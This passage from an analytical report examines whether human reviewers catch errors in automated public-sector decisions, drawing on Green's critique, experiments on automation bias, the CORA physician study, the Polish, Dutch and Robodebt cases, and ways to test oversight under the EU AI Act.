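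Huq's case is strongest for predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, where a reviewer may only replace the system's guess with a worse one. It is much weaker when the claimant has information that the system lacks. She can explain in one sentence that a certificate was misfiled. Her complaint may also reveal that the scanning office has misfiled hundreds of others, and Huq accepts that individual reviews can help diagnose faults in a system.

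His point about who asks for review is harder to answer. An agency can reduce the problem by automatically sending every severe refusal to an official, but then the review no longer depends on a request. If the official must also act before the payment stops, a person is making the decision again.

Of the three frameworks, only UNESCO's describes this kind of review, by a staff member who can correct a decision. The OECD Principles and the AI Act don't guarantee that an official will reconsider the case.

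For a parking fine or a short delay in a payment, human review on request addresses most of the concerns about dignity and judgement, provided that it is quick and the reviewer has real power to change the decision. But it comes too late for someone the state has already deported, or for a child in danger whose case the software closed without anyone reading it.

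## Does a human decision-maker catch the machine's errors?

Human review protects a disability claimant from a wrongful refusal only if the reviewer notices the error. Reviewers catch some errors, miss many others and sometimes replace a correct result with a wrong one. How well they do depends largely on whether they know something the system does not, and whether the agency lets them act on it.

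### Ben Green's critique

Legislators have mostly assumed that people can oversee AI systems. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals from around the world. Of these, 20 restricted "solely" automated decisions, 14 stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and 7 called for "meaningful" human involvement. The documents rarely cited evidence that oversight works.

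Green argues that most of the research suggests human decision-makers do not reliably catch the machine's errors. Automation bias leads to errors of omission, such as when an official never looks for a claimant's misfiled certificate because the system raised no alert. It also leads to errors of commission, such as when she has the certificate in front of her but still signs the refusal because the system's score is high.

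People also reject good advice, a tendency researchers call algorithm aversion. In several American jurisdictions, judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Police in London, by contrast, trusted a live facial recognition system too much, judging its matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

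Agencies usually buy a system because it predicts better than their staff, yet they then ask the same staff to find its mistakes. Green adds that judging a prediction can be harder than making one.

He is especially critical of rules against "solely" automated decisions. These rules have no effect on the many public systems that already involve an official, and they encourage other agencies to add an official who signs whatever the system produces. In the EU, the SCHUFA ruling has since made it harder to evade the rules this way.

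Green's other main objection is that oversight makes bad tools look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because there is no reason to use a score that isn't allowed to change any sentence.

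Oversight can also shift blame to junior staff. After Detroit police arrested a man on a false facial match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work and the department disciplined the detective, though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. This objection would hold even if reviewers were good at their job, because managers and suppliers choose the system.

Green would require agencies to justify an algorithm in writing and get approval from the public or an elected body before using it in high-stakes decisions. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure for surveillance technology, which city departments may use only with the council's consent. Green does not propose to abolish human oversight.

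Green would first require an agency to show that the algorithm belongs in the decision. He would ban some uses, including police facial recognition, however accurate the technology became. For the rest, he considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A reliable algorithm could make most or all decisions that need little discretion, and too much human involvement might make those decisions worse. An unreliable one should have no part in decisions that need a lot of discretion. In the remaining cases, people should decide without the algorithm unless research shows that it helps them.

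The agency would then have to test people and the algorithm together in a laboratory before launch. Green suggests starting with lay volunteers, because such experiments are quick and cheap, and then testing practitioners. This goes well beyond the AI Act's impact assessment, which requires a benefits agency to describe its oversight but not to prove that it works. Public approval is a less reliable safeguard, since a council may approve a harsh system for unpopular claimants.

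### Experiments with officials and other professionals

Research on public decisions is more mixed than Green's summary. In *Human–AI interactions in public sector decision making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) showed participants a prediction about a teacher's performance that other evidence contradicted. Participants were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than from a human expert, so the researchers found no automation bias.

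One study found that participants showed "selective adherence", following advice more readily when it predicted poor performance by a teacher from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the advice came from software or a person. The pattern did not appear in a repeat of the experiment with Dutch civil servants shortly after the childcare benefits scandal. The study suggests that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, officials can learn to resist the bias, though the effect may fade.

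The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger experiment on hiring and lending, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. The researchers first asked 528 people in Italy and Germany to do timed sums and to decide how much of a loan to pay back. They used the results to train AI models that predicted how applicants would perform. The "fair" models ignored gender and nationality. The "generic" models used both, and favoured men strongly and Germans slightly.

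In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs of these applicants. About a third had no AI advice, a third had advice from the fair AI, and a third had advice from the generic one. The professionals earned more if an applicant they chose did well.

The professionals followed the fair AI no more often than the generic, discriminatory one, although the researchers had explained the difference to them. Those without AI advice somewhat favoured women. Those advised by the fair AI showed no such preference, and those advised by the generic AI discriminated against women. The AI's bias affected their decisions even though they often rejected its advice. Even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the advice.

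These professionals were choosing between strangers for a few euros, so a caseworker who may face an appeal could behave differently. But follow-up interviews offer little reassurance, because the 13 volunteers interviewed said they would put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness.

In a randomised trial in an American court, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues varied whether a judge saw a pretrial risk tool's recommendations when deciding real cases (*Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, 2024). The recommendations did not make the judge's cash bail decisions more accurate.

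The most encouraging result from a public authority comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a tool to help decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. The tool predicts whether the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2020) found that staff overrode many of the tool's wrong scores, as Green acknowledges. Staff could compare a score with the report itself, which an official who sees only a name and a number cannot do.

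### When the system is more accurate than the official

Medicine offers some of the best recent experiments with language models, because researchers can compare each answer with a known correct one. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 questions about skin disease. They then saw an answer and cited sources from an AI assistant called CORA, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

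The published counts also make it possible to work out how often CORA was right by itself:

| Who was right at first | Cases | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|
| Physician and CORA | 473 | 467 |
| Only CORA | 171 | 110 |
| Only the physician | 48 | 31 |
| Neither | 44 | 0 |

CORA was right in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5%, and the physicians who had its help were right in 608. They corrected 31 of CORA's wrong answers but gave a wrong final answer in 67 cases where CORA was right. Letting physicians make the final decision therefore produced more errors in this experiment than accepting all of CORA's answers would have. CORA ran on a fairly modest model, Llama-4 Scout, so a stronger one might have widened the gap.

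Other trials have had similar results. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews three randomised trials, published between 2024 and 2026, in which physicians worked with AI. In the first, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning. In the later two, AI help improved their performance, but physicians with AI did not necessarily do better than the AI alone.

Whether an official's review improves decisions depends on more than how many errors she catches. Suppose a benefits system decides 50,000 claims a year and gets 2% of them wrong. An official who catches 60% of the errors corrects 600 decisions. If she also wrongly reverses 2% of the correct ones, she spoils 980. In general, review reduces the number of errors only if

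*error rate × share of errors caught > (1 − error rate) × share of correct results wrongly reversed.*

With these figures, the reviewer must wrongly reverse no more than about 1.2% of correct decisions. If the system improves until only 0.5% of its decisions are wrong, the limit falls to about 0.3%. A more accurate system therefore needs a more careful reviewer. However, *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a study of AI medical advice, warns that high accuracy can make people more likely to accept the remaining errors without noticing them.

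The formula counts all mistakes equally, but some do more harm than others. Wrongly stopping a disabled person's income may make her lose her home, whereas wrongly continuing a payment costs the agency money that it can sometimes recover. The agency could let the system grant claims and let officials reverse only its refusals. Some of their overrides would still be wrong, but none would take a benefit away from someone the system had found eligible. The American judges did the reverse when they detained people the tool had recommended for release.

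The physicians answering the medical questions also had no information that the system lacked, whereas a caseworker can telephone the claimant and learn something that is not in the file. An official who only rereads the file has no such advantage, so in that situation the case for letting the system decide, on accuracy grounds, grows stronger as the system improves.

### Poland, the Netherlands and Australia

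Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they could receive. Advisers could override the category, so a person formally made the decision. This power meant little in practice, according to *TechDispatch #2/2025*, a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025). Advisers had too many clients, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override. Some local managers discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

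An adviser in that position may know that a single mother is in the wrong category and still not change it. The adviser needs a manager who accepts overrides. A course on automation bias would not solve the problem, because automation bias is not the cause.

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority used a risk model to help choose which parents' claims to examine. One factor in the model was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how officials reviewed the high-scoring claims by hand without being given reasons for the scores. Their review did not stop the discrimination, and it may have made the suspicion look better founded than it was.

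Officials and courts also did much of the harm independently of the model. They applied the benefit rules so strictly that a small mistake could force a parent to repay a whole year's support. A caseworker who conscientiously checked each file against those rules would still have ruined families, because the rules themselves were part of the problem. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

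Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare claimants' reported income with tax records and demanded repayment where the two differed. The EDPS reports that employees were formally responsible for checking the debt notices, but that many processed them without proper review. Staff had the power to stop a notice and understood enough to do so, but managers discouraged this by setting targets that rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy.

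More careful staff would have caught many individual mistakes in Robodebt. But the scheme often estimated a claimant's fortnightly income by averaging a yearly figure. This method is wrong for anyone with irregular work, and it had no proper legal basis. An official who only checked the arithmetic would have confirmed a debt that did not exist. Someone had to question the method itself, and that decision belonged to people far senior to the staff who approved the notices. Robodebt was a fairly simple data-matching system, so this kind of failure does not require sophisticated AI.

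Each of the three cases failed a condition for effective oversight that the EDPS takes from research by Sterz and colleagues. Overseers need a way to intervene, enough information to judge the output, real freedom to override it, and intentions that suit the role. Polish advisers lacked the freedom, Dutch officials lacked the information, and Robodebt's targets distorted the overseers' intentions. An organisation chart would have shown human review in all three countries without revealing these problems.

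### Testing oversight under Article 14

A market surveillance authority that inspects the claimant's agency must decide whether people can "effectively" oversee the agency's system, as Article 14 of the AI Act requires. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to find out.

The inspector could use a checklist to confirm that the agency has told overseers about automation bias, that they have had training on the system's limits, and that there is a stop button. These checks take little effort, and a missing stop button is easy to spot. But the Polish job centres could have met a requirement for a power to override. Langer and colleagues warn that a checklist may show that an organisation has followed a procedure without showing that the procedure reduces any risk. The list could also grow without end,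 for instance to include the skills an overseer needs and the longest shift they may work.

Alternatively, the agency could run an experiment in which officials decide 200 old claims under normal working conditions, including 20 for which the system's recommendation is known to be wrong. The inspector would count how many of the 20 errors the officials caught and how many of the 180 correct recommendations they wrongly reversed. The second count is needed because an official who rejected every recommendation would catch all 20 errors.

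The results of such a test are hard to interpret. If an official catches 14 of the 20 errors, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 85%, so the agency would need to test more cases or more officials. She also knows she is being tested, and it is much easier to stay alert for an hour than for a year. In her normal work she might decide 12 claims a day, and with an error rate of 2% she would see a wrong recommendation only about once every four days.

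Someone must also decide which recommendations were wrong. This is simple for a misfiled certificate but difficult for a judgement about whether a person can work, because two doctors may disagree. Fairness is even harder to judge, because it has several definitions and no system can satisfy them all at once. An inspector could ask a panel to settle the disputed cases beforehand, but the test would then measure agreement with the panel.

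The word "effective" has no agreed threshold either. It could mean that officials catch most errors, make fewer errors than the system would alone, or prevent the most serious harm. The official who corrects 600 wrong decisions but overturns 980 correct ones meets the first standard but not the second. She might meet the third if nearly all the 600 were wrongful refusals. Langer and colleagues fear that, without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because an organisation can always explain afterwards why its approach was the best available.

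They suggest combining the methods, with an experiment where the checklist leaves doubt. For public authorities, it would make sense to go further and require an experiment whenever a system refuses essential benefits. The cost is more reasonable for an agency with 50,000 claims a year than for a village with 30. Agencies that use the same system could share some of the testing, but not all of it, because staff may behave very differently with the same software in an office with a quota.

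### Possible remedies

The most obvious remedy is to give officials more time per case, though this helps only if they have evidence to examine. Research gives some support for this, as studies reviewed in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* link time pressure and complex tasks to greater overreliance. The EDPS accordingly wants organisations to match review time to the difficulty of the decision. Corrêa and colleagues criticise the AI Act for not addressing the duration of oversight.

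Green cites experiments in which people worked better with an algorithm when they had to form a preliminary view first. A benefits official could record whether she would grant the claim before seeing the system's answer. The agency would also learn when the system had changed her mind. This method does not eliminate overreliance. In the CORA study, all the physicians first answered alone. When they were right and CORA was wrong, they abandoned their answer in 15 of 23 cases where a citation seemed to support CORA's answer, and in two of 25 where none did.

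Explanations, which regulators often recommend as an aid to oversight, can mislead the person checking the machine. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. Their choices became less accurate when a wrong recommendation came with a simple, readable explanation. In the benefits office, a link to the claimant's own medical report would be safer than a fluent paragraph about it, if the official opens the report.

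*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), the full report on the hiring and lending experiment, recommends guidance on when to override, a way for users to justify their overrides, and monitoring of the outcomes. Records of overrides could show, for example, that one office reverses refusals for German applicants but rarely for Italians. Such records are more useful for finding patterns like this than for preventing a particular mistake.

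Records can also do harm if officials must give reasons only when they disagree with the system. If agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes a page of writing, a busy official has an incentive to agree. Asking for a short reason in both cases would remove that incentive. Some agencies also require a supervisor to approve each override, a practice Green thinks researchers should evaluate. It might stop the harmful overrides he describes, but it might equally make all overrides rare, as they were in the Polish job centres.

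An agency can seed an official's normal work with known mistakes and see whether she finds them. Airport security software similarly adds images of fake weapons to X-ray scans of luggage. Seeding would solve part of the problem with laboratory tests, because officials would not know which cases were artificial. Prompt feedback could also help them improve. Participants in the hiring and lending study complained that they never learned whether their decisions, or the AI's, were right.

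The evidence for using this method in welfare decisions is still indirect. The method tests only for mistakes the agency thought of, so officials might become good at spotting altered dates but still miss a misread diagnosis. The agency must also make sure that no seeded refusal reaches a real claimant. If managers use the results to punish staff, officials may protect themselves by overriding the system too often.

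If each of two reviewers misses 40% of errors and they work independently, both will miss only 16%. That calculation fails if the second reviewer sees the first one's approval, or if the same evidence misleads both. The AI Act's two-person check on biometric matches has this weakness. In a benefits office, the second reviewer would add more by phoning the claimant than by rereading the file.
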